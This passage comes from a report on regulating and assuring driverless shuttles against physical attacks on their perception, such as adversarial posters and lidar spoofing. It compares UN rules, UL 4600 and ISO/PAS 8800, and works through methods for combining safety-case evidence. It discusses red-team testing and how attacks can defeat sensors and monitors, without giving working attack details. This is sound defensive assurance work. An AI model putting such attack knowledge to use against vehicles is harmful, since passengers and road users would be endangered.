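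It is also easier for auditors to confirm that a procedure exists than to judge how well people carry it out. A written penetration-testing procedure looks much the same whether the testers are experts or have never used a lidar.

Process evidence also loses its value if the manufacturer stops carrying out the process. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Germany asked in May 2026 what should happen to safety duties when a manufacturer goes out of business. The manufacturer's shuttles might stay in service with nobody checking whether a new attack works on them.

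### The case for testing the vehicle

If the shuttle hits the dummy car during a valid test, the resilience claim is false, however good the developer's procedures are. A successful attack also gives the developer something specific to fix.

The authority can also use its sample to check the manufacturer's documents. Suppose the technical service repeats ten of the developer's tests, chosen at random. If 20% of the documented results were wrong, the chance of finding at least one error would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only 2% were wrong, it would be about 18%. A small sample can therefore expose a manufacturer whose documents contain many errors, but it will probably miss an isolated error. It also cannot reveal an attack that the manufacturer never tested.

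This check works only if whoever finds a wrong result can also act on the management system. At present, one authority can certify the system and another can approve the vehicle. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed requiring the same authority to do both.

Product tests could also become cheaper. The UK plans to draft rules for approving components under the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If those rules covered lidars, a specialist laboratory could test one lidar for every manufacturer that uses it, although the result would still apply only at the component level.

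Tests of the shuttle support the claim that the attacks tried so far do not work on the current version, while audits support the claim that the developer will notice and respond when that changes. An authority that relied on audits alone would have no direct evidence about the shuttle's behaviour.

### The Dutch proposal

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed relying more heavily on process evidence for vehicle AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its presentation to a UN working group, the Netherlands recommended that manufacturers have an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The system would cover data, model development, verification and validation, change control and monitoring in service. Authorities would then not need special test procedures for AI products or have to reapprove a model after each update.

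This is one country's proposal and not yet a draft rule. The working group has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The idea fits a wider trend. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's new rules for automated driving also rely more on management systems and safety cases than on fixed tests with pass marks.

The Dutch have a point about updates. If the shuttle's software changes every month and each approval takes 17 days, the authority would spend more than half the year on one model. A test procedure written into a regulation would also take years to change, while new attacks appear every few months.

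But old product evidence stops being reliable after an update, because retraining can make a model vulnerable to a poster that it used to resist. Under the present regulation, a manufacturer must notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and the authority can require further tests. If the Dutch proposal removed that step for model updates, the authority could have only an audit of the company and tests of a version no longer in service.

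The working group's draft list of AI risks, from May 2026, includes lack of robustness and insufficient test coverage, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An auditor can check whether a developer has a procedure for measuring robustness, but only tests on the model can show how robust it is.

These tests need not involve a new approval each time. As described earlier, a standard program can design new patches against each software version in about a day. The AI management system could require the developer to run such a program before every update and send the results to the authority, which could repeat a few of the tests without warning. The developer could still release updates every month, and the authority would have recent evidence about the software driving the shuttle.

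## What assessors of automated driving safety cases accept

A driverless shuttle needs cybersecurity approval, but an assessor also has to judge whether the automated driving system as a whole is safe enough to carry passengers. The developer's main evidence for this is its safety case. A poster that hides a parked car from the shuttle's perception system matters to that judgment even if nobody classes it as a cyber threat, because the shuttle would still hit the car.

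### Who checks the safety case

| Assessor | What the assessor can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval authority | The safety case, audits, demonstrations and extra tests | Staff may lack experience of attacks on sensors |
| Technical service | The same documents and tests, on the authority's behalf | The authority makes the final decision |
| Independent reviewer | Whatever access the developer or the rules provide | Cannot stop a launch without the power to do so |
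| Internal reviewer | In principle, any company document | Shares an employer with the people who want to launch |

HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposed that developers send the regulator a safety case report with four kinds of evidence: a definition of the vehicle and its operation, an analysis of its safety, reports of its tests and a description of the company's safety management. The report would also need an argument that the evidence is complete enough to support the claims.

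In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority has to approve a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible topics, including safety cases and testing methods but not cybersecurity, which could still come up under another heading.

### The UN rules of June 2026

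The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules for automated driving in two forms with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. Global technical regulation No. 26 is for parties to a separate 1998 agreement, including the US, and each party decides how to put it into national law.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, describes most of what a manufacturer has to provide.

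1. Safety management audit. The developer runs a management system that covers the shuttle from design to the end of its service, with regular internal and external audits. An auditor could check who decides whether a newly published lidar attack requires a new test.

2. Safety case. The developer sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the shuttle is free from unreasonable risk. It also describes the operating conditions, such as the roads, weather, light and other traffic.

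3. Credible tests. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real roads. The authority judges whether each test environment suits its purpose, including the simulator.

4. Confirmatory tests. The authority may run tests of its own to check the developer's claims. It could, for example, put one of the developer's posters on a dummy car and watch the shuttle approach.

5. In-service reporting. The developer monitors the shuttles, investigates safety problems and reports them to the authority. A data recorder on each shuttle stores what happened.

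The rules set broad requirements, such as that the system must detect and respond to objects relevant to its driving, but no numerical pass mark for withstanding physical attacks. A score of 94% on a robustness test suite is therefore not grounds for an authority to reject a shuttle, though the authority can reject an argument that relies on that score to rule out an adaptive attack.

In-service reporting can fail to record near misses caused by attacks on perception. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on safety indicators for such reporting, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Judged by distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than normal driving about 88% of the time. But if a vehicle calculates that distance from its own perception outputs, an attack that hides the car ahead also hides the near miss. Finding it later would require raw sensor data.

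### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around the end of January 2027. This formal notice is a better authority than UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which gave a date about a month after the June vote.

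The global technical regulation does not directly affect a manufacturer until a country adopts it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country should start its own process for incorporating some or all of the text. A country that cannot do so has to tell the UN forum why.

Negotiators are also preparing a guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that puts explanations and examples beside the regulatory text and covers simulation, safety cases and confirmatory testing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working party asked for a revised version to be discussed in November 2026 and possibly adopted in March 2027. If that schedule holds, Regulation No. 185 could be in force for about two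 months before assessors have an agreed guide to applying it.

In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in the automated driving regulation have no assessment instructions, and some assessment instructions match no requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A second phase of negotiations will take up such questions, starting with a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December. The meeting's agenda includes safety cases and systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task. The negotiators have until January 2029 to deliver their proposals.

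### Where a physical attack fits

The new rules address cybersecurity mainly through existing ones. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security testing, describes cybersecurity as a responsibility throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with UN Regulation No. 155. Neither AUTOCRYPT's account nor Sidley's mentions adversarial patches or lidar spoofing. The only manipulation Sidley's summary mentions is tampering with the data recorder.

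The UK wanted more detail on cybersecurity during drafting. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025) lists four UK proposals on the subject between July and October 2025, including one for a separate annex. If the final rules only refer to Regulation No. 155, the developer and the authority will again be arguing about whether a poster used to attack perception is a "cyber threat".

The general safety requirements offer a more promising route because they require the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Such a driver would see a parked car with a strange pattern on its bumper and stop. If the pattern makes the shuttle hit the car, the shuttle has done worse than that driver in the situation the resilience claim describes. The comparison also works for lidar spoofing, since a person doesn't need laser echoes to see a car. It works less well for a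 bright light, which might also dazzle a person.

A developer could answer that the comparison concerns overall safety, so a shuttle that prevents many ordinary crashes might be safer than a human driver even if one poster can defeat it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed wording that would have manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison, without presuming that any one approach is better. One developer could then compare collision rates over a year, while another compares responses in particular situations.

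An assessor's choice between collision rates and a comparison of particular situations largely determines whether attacks affect the assessment. Only the comparison can single out the most effective attack poster that the testers found, so an assessor who wants evidence about attackers should insist on it, even if the developer also supplies collision rates.

The developer might also argue that such an attack is not reasonably foreseeable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, complained that the draft contains no guidance on how to quantify foreseeability or how many scenarios are sufficient. The complaint is fair, and the lack of guidance could let a developer exclude rare attacks from the safety case. But researchers have published track tests of spoofers and printed patches for years, so it would be a weak argument that nobody could have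 foreseen such attacks. A developer could more credibly argue that an attack is unlikely on a particular route, but would need separate evidence for that.

Reporting rules could also miss an attack. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to broaden one reportable event from a "compromised" safety-relevant control unit to any cybersecurity threat identified to such a unit, including threats that have not yet caused damage. The event would still concern only the vehicle's computers, which all keep working as designed when a poster fools the perception system. A serious collision would have to be reported whatever its cause, but a near miss caused by a poster might not fit either category.

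### How independent the reviewer should be

The draft rules call for an independent review of the safety case. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, wanted any version NHTSA adopts to include independent assessment by the agency or outside experts. Without it, the organisation argued, the manufacturer alone would decide whether a vehicle is safe enough, and the safety case would become a paperwork exercise.

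Consumer Reports also found public support for a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect other road users as well as people do. In a survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported such a test and 20% somewhat supported it. The test would be useful, but a shuttle could pass it by detecting ordinary cars and still miss a car with an adversarial patch. The organisation's comments do not mention attacks.

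The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the global regulation but objected that the draft did not specify whether the safety case reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications the reviewer needs, or who is responsible if a problem emerges after the reviewer approves a safety case. The Alliance wanted developers to be able to use internal reviewers who are sufficiently separate from the development team, as allowed by ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics. The standard's strictest level of independence requires separate management, resources and release authority, which a different department of the same company can provide.

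An internal reviewer can read the source code and question the engineers without negotiating access, while an outside reviewer is less exposed to pressure from a launch date. Neither helps much if they have never seen a spoofing attack. For the shuttle, it would be sensible to have an internal reviewer assess the whole safety case and an outside team with experience of attacking lidars review the part about attackers.

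The Alliance also claimed that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft expects. The Alliance has an interest in lighter oversight, but the claim is plausible for perception attacks. The Italian criteria for cybersecurity assessors, for instance, require no knowledge of machine learning or lidar. Replacing confirmatory testing with an audit of the manufacturer's tests, as the Alliance prefers, would make the problem worse. An inexperienced auditor could easily accept a report of 300 failed attacks without noticing that the testers used a weak spoofer.

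Regulation No. 185's competence requirement for approval authorities applies only to the authority that grants the approval, the UK's representative explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Other countries then recognise that approval, so if the first authority overlooks spoofing, the gap can go uncorrected in those countries too.

Commercial assessors can have conflicts of interest too. AUTOCRYPT describes itself as an authorised technical service provider and also sells software that produces compliance reports for manufacturers. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, but an authority should make sure that a company is not assessing its own work.

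### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, gives the developer long lists of topics that the safety case must address or justify leaving out, including whether machine learning copes with variation in its inputs. It doesn't prescribe a particular road test or set an acceptable crash rate. It requires a security plan but largely leaves the plan's technical content to security standards.

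Under UL 4600, the developer checks its own safety case, and then an assessor examines it. The assessor must be technically competent and independent of the development team, but doesn't have to be a government body. A good assessor of the shuttle would probably object if the safety case never considered posters. The assessor would find it harder to judge whether a month of attack testing was enough, because the standard gives no figure.

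ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires an argument that the AI components are safe enough for their role, supported by evidence about the training data, testing and performance in service. Developers can turn robustness, among other properties, into a specific requirement. For the shuttle, the requirement could be that the camera software must detect a parked car early enough to stop despite glare, dirt or a partly hidden bumper.

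The specification mainly covers errors and inadequate performance, not vehicle security. A developer can use it to organise evidence on robustness, but needs security engineering to work out what an attacker might do. Because the specification builds on ISO 26262, the developer can use that standard's levels of independence when choosing reviewers.

### How reviewers work in a trial

Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021) is guidance for people who decide whether an automated vehicle trial may go ahead. Zenzic coordinates a group of UK test sites for these vehicles. The framework divides the safety case into an operational part on how staff run the trial, a system part on the vehicle itself and a security part on attackers.

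The amount of evidence needed depends on the trial. Zenzic calls a trial preliminary if the shuttle runs on a closed track with a safety driver who can take over through ordinary controls. The reviewer then concentrates on the risk assessment and the working instructions for staff. A trial without such a driver is advanced, and the reviewer should consider every part of the guidance, including security.

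The security part covers, in order, identifying threats, checking whether the defences work, and monitoring and incident management. It also covers how a security problem could affect safety. Before looking at any test results, a reviewer following this order could ask the shuttle's developer why a poster is missing from the list of threats. The guidance doesn't impose a format, so a developer with an existing safety case need not rewrite it.

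Zenzic's guidance covers only research and development trials. A site may accept a trial with a safety driver because the driver can brake when the software misses a car, so its acceptance is not evidence that the software can be trusted without a driver.

### What the frameworks require

The table compares the main kinds of evidence. The UN column is based on the summaries published by Sidley and AUTOCRYPT, so "not named" means neither lists that evidence as a requirement. In the other two columns, "no set test" means the developer has to choose and justify a method.

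| Evidence | UN automated driving rules | UL 4600 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured safety argument | Required | Required | Required for AI components |
| Evidence about safety management | Required, with audits | Required | Required for AI development |
| Testing and validation | Required: simulation, track and road | Required, methods open | Required for AI components |
| Monitoring in service | Required | Required | Required |
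| Cybersecurity | Consistent with UN Regulation No. 155 | Security plan required | Mostly left to security standards |
| Robustness of machine learning | Not named | Required, no set test | Named as an example property |
| Attacks with posters or lidar spoofers | Not named | No set test | No set test |
| Mathematical certificates against patches | Not named | No set test | No set test |

The first four rows are mostly about organising the case and keeping it up to date. The last two cover the evidence that bears most directly on the shuttle's claim, and they also give the developer the most freedom. The developer can submit adaptive attack tests under any of the three frameworks, but an assessor who wants them will usually have to ask.

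### What assessors are known to have accepted

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, so no authority has approved a vehicle under it, and there is no public record of how authorities apply it to physical attacks. Even after the first approvals, there may be no such record if the published documents give only the vehicle model and the result.

A vehicle's presence on public roads is weak evidence that its perception withstands physical attacks. A robotaxi in a US city has not passed a federal review of its safety case. A vehicle with European cybersecurity approval has passed an audit and some tests, but the approval alone does not show that anyone tested its lidar against a laser attack. An assessor's certificate for a safety case has the same limitation unless the assessor states which attacks the case covered.

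Developers have reasons to keep the details private. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that reviews could expose trade secrets, and suggested confidentiality agreements and redacted public versions. A full list of near-successful attacks would also help an attacker. But the shuttle's developer could publish the wording of its resilience claim, the software version, the number of days and runs, and the assessor's reasons for accepting or rejecting the evidence, without revealing any poster designs.

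## Combining different kinds of evidence into confidence

A developer might give an assessor a red-team report, a score on a fixed test suite, an analysis of sensor fusion, a monitor test and a simulation campaign. None of these alone establishes that an attacker cannot make the shuttle hit a parked car. Together, these weak pieces of evidence make a strong case only if they would be wrong for different reasons.

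### Multiplying odds

A piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose a shuttle that meets the claim always passes a certain test, and a shuttle that doesn't meet it passes one time in five. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 5. With two tests, the calculation is:

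odds after both = odds before × ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given the first

From even odds, two independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, raise the odds to 25 to 1, or 96%. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, perhaps because both use the same photographs, its likelihood ratio given the first result is 1, so the odds stay at 5 to 1, or 83%.

Most real evidence falls in between. Suppose that if the claim is false, there is a 10% chance that a shared mistake, such as a simulator that makes every spoofer too weak, lets the shuttle pass every test. Each test can have a ratio of 5 on its own, but two passes now give 9 to 1. Five give 10 to 1, or 91%, compared with 3,125 to 1 if the tests were independent. A hundred more tests would not help, because the combined ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the probability of the shared mistake. The developer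 would gain far more from correcting the simulator than from running a sixth test on it.

### When good news lowers confidence

Safety engineers call a separate line of argument for the same claim a leg. A backup channel that can do the whole job never makes a system less reliable. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood examined whether diversity could strengthen arguments too.

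Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a two-legged argument that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg was a long series of tests without a failure, and the other was a mathematical proof that the software matches its specification. The tests depend on an oracle, the means of judging whether each output is correct, and the proof depends on the specification. Someone who misunderstands what the system should do may get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

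In one example, either leg of the argument alone left 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%. The second leg clearly helped, but the remaining doubt was about three times the 1.4% obtained by multiplying the doubts as if the legs were independent.

In another example, 10,006 tests without a failure raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%. A successful proof alone would have raised it to 96.6%. But adding the proof to the tests reduced confidence to 96.7%.

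This happened because the imagined expert was almost certain beforehand that the specification was right, but thought that only about 1% of such systems were completely free of faults. The proof therefore had less than a 1% chance of succeeding if the specification was right, whereas it was assumed always to succeed if the specification was wrong. Its success raised the expert's probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert also believed that a wrong specification usually came with a wrong oracle, so the tests lost some of their value as evidence too.

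Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts hold such beliefs, and some of the inputs look unrealistic. But something similar could easily happen with the shuttle. Suppose a red team reports that its spoofer had no effect, even on stopping distance. Before the test, the assessor thought there was a 5% chance that the spoofer was broken, and that a working one would have no effect only 2% of the time. After the report, the chance that it was broken is 72%. If the developer also used that spoofer to calibrate the simulator, the simulation results become doubtful too.

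### How strong each piece is

An assessor has to judge the individual pieces before combining them. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, suggest what to ask about a performance figure:

- Could these samples expose the faults that matter?
- Is the figure related to the performance that safety requires?
- Do the samples represent the conditions of use?
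- Does the result extend to inputs nobody tested?

They applied these questions to a network that must recognise partly hidden pedestrians. In 383 street images from Munich, they covered the lower half of each detected pedestrian and examined ten of the network's feature maps, which are internal outputs that respond to particular patterns. The maps responded to the lower body in 80% to 85% of cases when it was visible and in 5% to 25% when it was covered. An attacker might exploit this dependence on particular body parts, which counting missed pedestrians would not have revealed.

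Burton and colleagues concluded that existing performance tests have only limited value for a safety case. They also considered exhaustively searching for harmful changes around chosen images, but the results depend heavily on which images are chosen, and it is unclear how to extend them to others. In *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) similarly doubted the value of proofs about small changes to individual images, because nobody can list every future image and an attacker can simply cover a stop sign.

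### Assurance 2.0 and eliminative argument

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and checking safety cases. According to *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), assessors first check whether the main claim would logically follow if all its subclaims were true. They then look for defeaters, and the developer must refute each one or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. Assessors calculate a probability only after these steps.

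A suite score of 96% means that the software found the car in 96% of the patched photographs. This result supports the more useful claim, that no permitted poster can hide the car from the shuttle, only if the photographs include the most harmful posters an attacker could make. If they don't, an assessor should reject the inference without calculating anything.

In an eliminative argument, confidence grows as the developer rules out reasons for doubt, called defeaters. If the developer has listed ten defeaters and eliminated eight, the result is "8 of 10". The assessor should concentrate on the remaining two, because the fraction is easy to distort. It drops to 8 of 11 when somebody thinks of another defeater, even though the shuttle is unchanged, and a developer who thinks of few defeaters can easily score 100%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI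 safety cases*, recommend having people from outside the company search for defeaters.

When Bloomfield and Rushby do calculate a probability, the rule they use depends on how the subclaims relate to each other. The table uses their example of three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Relationship between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
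| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part | Take the average | 85% |
| They address the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
| They address doubts independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three figures can give a confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the rule used to combine them, so the assessor should examine the choice of rule at least as closely as the figures.

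Averaging is particularly risky when there is an attacker. In another of their examples, confidence is 90% for one hazard, 95% for a second and 80% for everything else. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average is 90.5%. This makes sense if the weights reflect each part's share of the risk, but an attacker can choose the weakest part every time. If the claim is that nobody can exploit any of the three, confidence cannot exceed 80%, and it could be as low as 65%, depending on how the doubts are related.

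Bloomfield and Rushby previously recommended the first two rules in the table, but now keep them for special cases because they produce very low confidence figures for large arguments. Barrett and colleagues had run into this problem with part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

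### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show how facts and test results depend on each other. Each item has a table of probabilities, and when an assessor changes one item, software recalculates the rest.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to model software that has passed its tests. The test result depends on the software and the oracle, both of which depend on the specification. With their invented inputs, correct software passes 98.5% of the time and faulty software 33% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3. The inputs imply 98.5% confidence that the software is correct before any test, and a pass raises this only to 99.5%.

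The network is more useful for finding out what would improve the test. Requiring a specification that is easy to test against lowered the pass rate for faulty software to 13% and raised the ratio to about 7.5. For the shuttle, an assessor could add an item for whether the red team's spoofer was as strong as the claim allows, and connect it to every test that relied on that spoofer. Setting the item to "no" would show how much the confidence depends on the spoofer's strength.

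Littlewood and Wright's model was also a Bayesian network, and they warn against trusting such networks too readily. Their model was heavily simplified but still had 12 adjustable inputs. They worked through the algebra and found out why a successful proof could lower confidence. They doubt that anyone would have noticed such effects from the usual numerical output.

### Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic

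A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Dempster–Shafer theory separates these cases by dividing belief among "true", "false" and "unknown".

Suppose an assessor gives a red-team report 60% for "true" and 40% for "unknown", and a simulation 50% for each. Dempster's rule multiplies the two unknown shares, which leaves 20% unknown and 80% true. The rule assumes independent sources, so if the simulation relies on the red team's recordings, the 80% includes some evidence twice.

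Suppose the simulation had given 50% to "false" instead of "true". The rule discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest, giving 43% true, 29% false and 29% unknown. If the unknown share is large, the assessor should ask for more tests, while a large false share suggests a problem with the shuttle. But an assessor should not use the rule to discount a collision on the track.

Subjective logic uses the same three shares and can calculate them from counts. With *r* successes and *s* failures, the usual rule is:

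- belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, applied subjective logic to a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. Belief was 95.6%, disbelief 4.3% and uncertainty 0.08%. They then added uncertainty by hand because they were unsure of the images' quality. That was sensible because the formula doesn't account for variety, so including every image twice would have halved the uncertainty.

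Their method also updates confidence while the vehicle is in use. Confidence rises while a safety measure stays within its limit and drops immediately after a violation. An assessor could treat such a drop as a reason to investigate. This approach suits claims that ordinary driving tests, such as a limit on false alarms. It would be misleading for the resilience claim, because confidence would rise every month that nobody attacked the shuttle.

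### Can anyone trust the numbers?

In their NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related approach, and one used weighted averages. For nine of the methods, they found examples that produced implausible results. They could not test the other three because the published examples of those methods were unsuitable.

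Some methods of combining confidence in subclaims give high overall confidence even when 19 subclaims are well supported and a twentieth has almost no support. Others give different results depending on how the argument is divided. Averaging subclaims at 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. A developer could raise the average this way by presenting one test suite as ten. In a third case, reducing confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 85% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

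Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the methods help. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, of whom 13 agreed that the team's method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system may enter service.

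Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using Assurance 2.0 would reject an argument with an almost unsupported subclaim before anyone calculated an average. They consider the splitting example contrived, because each tenth of a test campaign should earn less confidence than the whole. Their method multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so 0.01% confidence in the list would reduce the final figure to 0.009%.

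These replies deal with the absurd cases but are less convincing when an assessor accepts a subclaim with some reservations. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They support their method with worked examples, so the request for validation has not been met. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, adopt Assurance 2.0 but list measuring confidence and managing residual doubt among its limitations.

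Many of these calculations rest on the idea that a claim can be treated as true once the calculated belief in it exceeds a set threshold (Nešić and colleagues, 2021). Without better validation, an assessor shouldn't approve a shuttle on that basis. The slides *CLARISSA Confidence Measures* describe a more modest use, in which assessors use the numbers to keep track of weak parts, compare arguments and consider the remaining risks, but not to determine the overall decision. Barrett and colleagues' experience supports this use, since they found it hard to produce credible numbers, but trying to do so helped improve the safety case.

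### The shuttle's five pieces of evidence

Suppose the developer submits the following evidence for a shuttle that now runs software version 4.3. The figures are invented for this example, and the red-team report is from the track exercise described earlier.

| Evidence | Result | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team report | No collisions in 30 track runs of each of 8 attacks on version 4.1 | The team dropped 11 attacks after bench tests; one spoofing attack used up three-quarters of the stopping margin |
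| Suite score | Version 4.3 finds the car in 96% of patched images | Nobody designed the patches against version 4.3; the score does not show whether the shuttle stops |
| Fusion analysis | In simulations of version 4.1, a poster defeats the camera in 10% of approaches and a spoofer defeats the lidar in 10%, so the developer calculates 1% for both | Nobody measured how often both fail together |
| Monitor test | The monitor in version 4.3 raises the alarm in time in 95% of replayed spoofing runs | Nobody designed an attack to evade the monitor |
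| Simulation campaign | No collisions in 10,000 approaches by version 4.3 | The simulated spoofer copies the red team's device; simulated posters may differ from printed ones |

The developer can refute some of these defeaters one at a time, for example by testing the 11 discarded attacks on the track. Assumptions that several pieces of evidence share are more serious. In the next table, "yes" means the evidence depends on the assumption.

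| Assumption | Red team | Suite | Fusion | Monitor | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The red team's spoofer is as strong as any the claim permits | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The simulator draws posters as the real camera would record them | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Results for version 4.1 also apply to version 4.3 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| A poster and a spoofer used together are no more dangerous than either alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

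The resilience claim explicitly covers an attacker who uses a poster and a spoofer together, but all five pieces of evidence come from testing them separately. The developer could have obtained all five results even if the joint attack works.

If five tests were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 5, they would raise even odds to 3,125 to 1, or 99.97%. But suppose the assessor thinks that, if the claim is false, there is a 50% chance that the reason is an attack none of the tests could reveal. The combined ratio then cannot exceed 2, and confidence cannot exceed 67%. The 50% is a judgement, but even an assessor who chose 30% could be at most 77% confident.

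The claim as written therefore does not survive. A much narrower one does:

> Each of the eight listed attacks, used alone, makes version 4.1 of the shuttle hit a stationary car in less than about 10% of approaches on the track in daylight and dry weather.

The 30 failed runs support this with 95% confidence for each attack separately. The suite score and the simulations are useful for detecting whether version 4.3 has become worse, but they do not show that the track result holds for that version.

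Barrett and colleagues suggest deciding which defeater to investigate first by considering how it affects the argument's logic and confidence in the argument, how likely the defeater is to be right, and how much effort it would take to resolve. The joint attack comes first by those criteria, and the red team already has the posters and the spoofer. Repeating the 240 original runs on version 4.3 would take another five eight-hour days, at ten minutes a run. The developer should then hire a different team with a different spoofer, since the original team might repeat its mistakes.

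### What a newly published attack removes

Suppose researchers publish a pulse pattern that hides a parked car from the shuttle's lidar on every approach. The red team's spoofing runs and the simulations that copied the team's device are no longer evidence about the strongest available spoofer. Neither is the monitor test, which replayed recordings of the old pattern. In the fusion analysis, the chance of defeating both sensors rises from 1% to 10%, even if the failures are independent. The suite score and the track runs with posters are unaffected.

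A published program that designs better posters for the shuttle's camera would undermine the suite score and the poster runs, but would not affect the lidar results. The safety case should list these dependencies in advance, so nobody has to work them out while shuttles are carrying passengers.

The developer also has to act on the list. Barrett and colleagues considered a similar commitment, to take a dangerous AI system out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. They were 48% confident that monitoring would detect the attack within a day, 81% confident that staff would then update the safety case within five days, and 56% confident that staff would take the system offline within another day. Because each step depends on the one before, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the figures, which gives 22% confidence in the whole response. The shuttle's developer could rehearse the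 same steps with an invented publication and time how long it takes until no shuttle runs without a safety driver.
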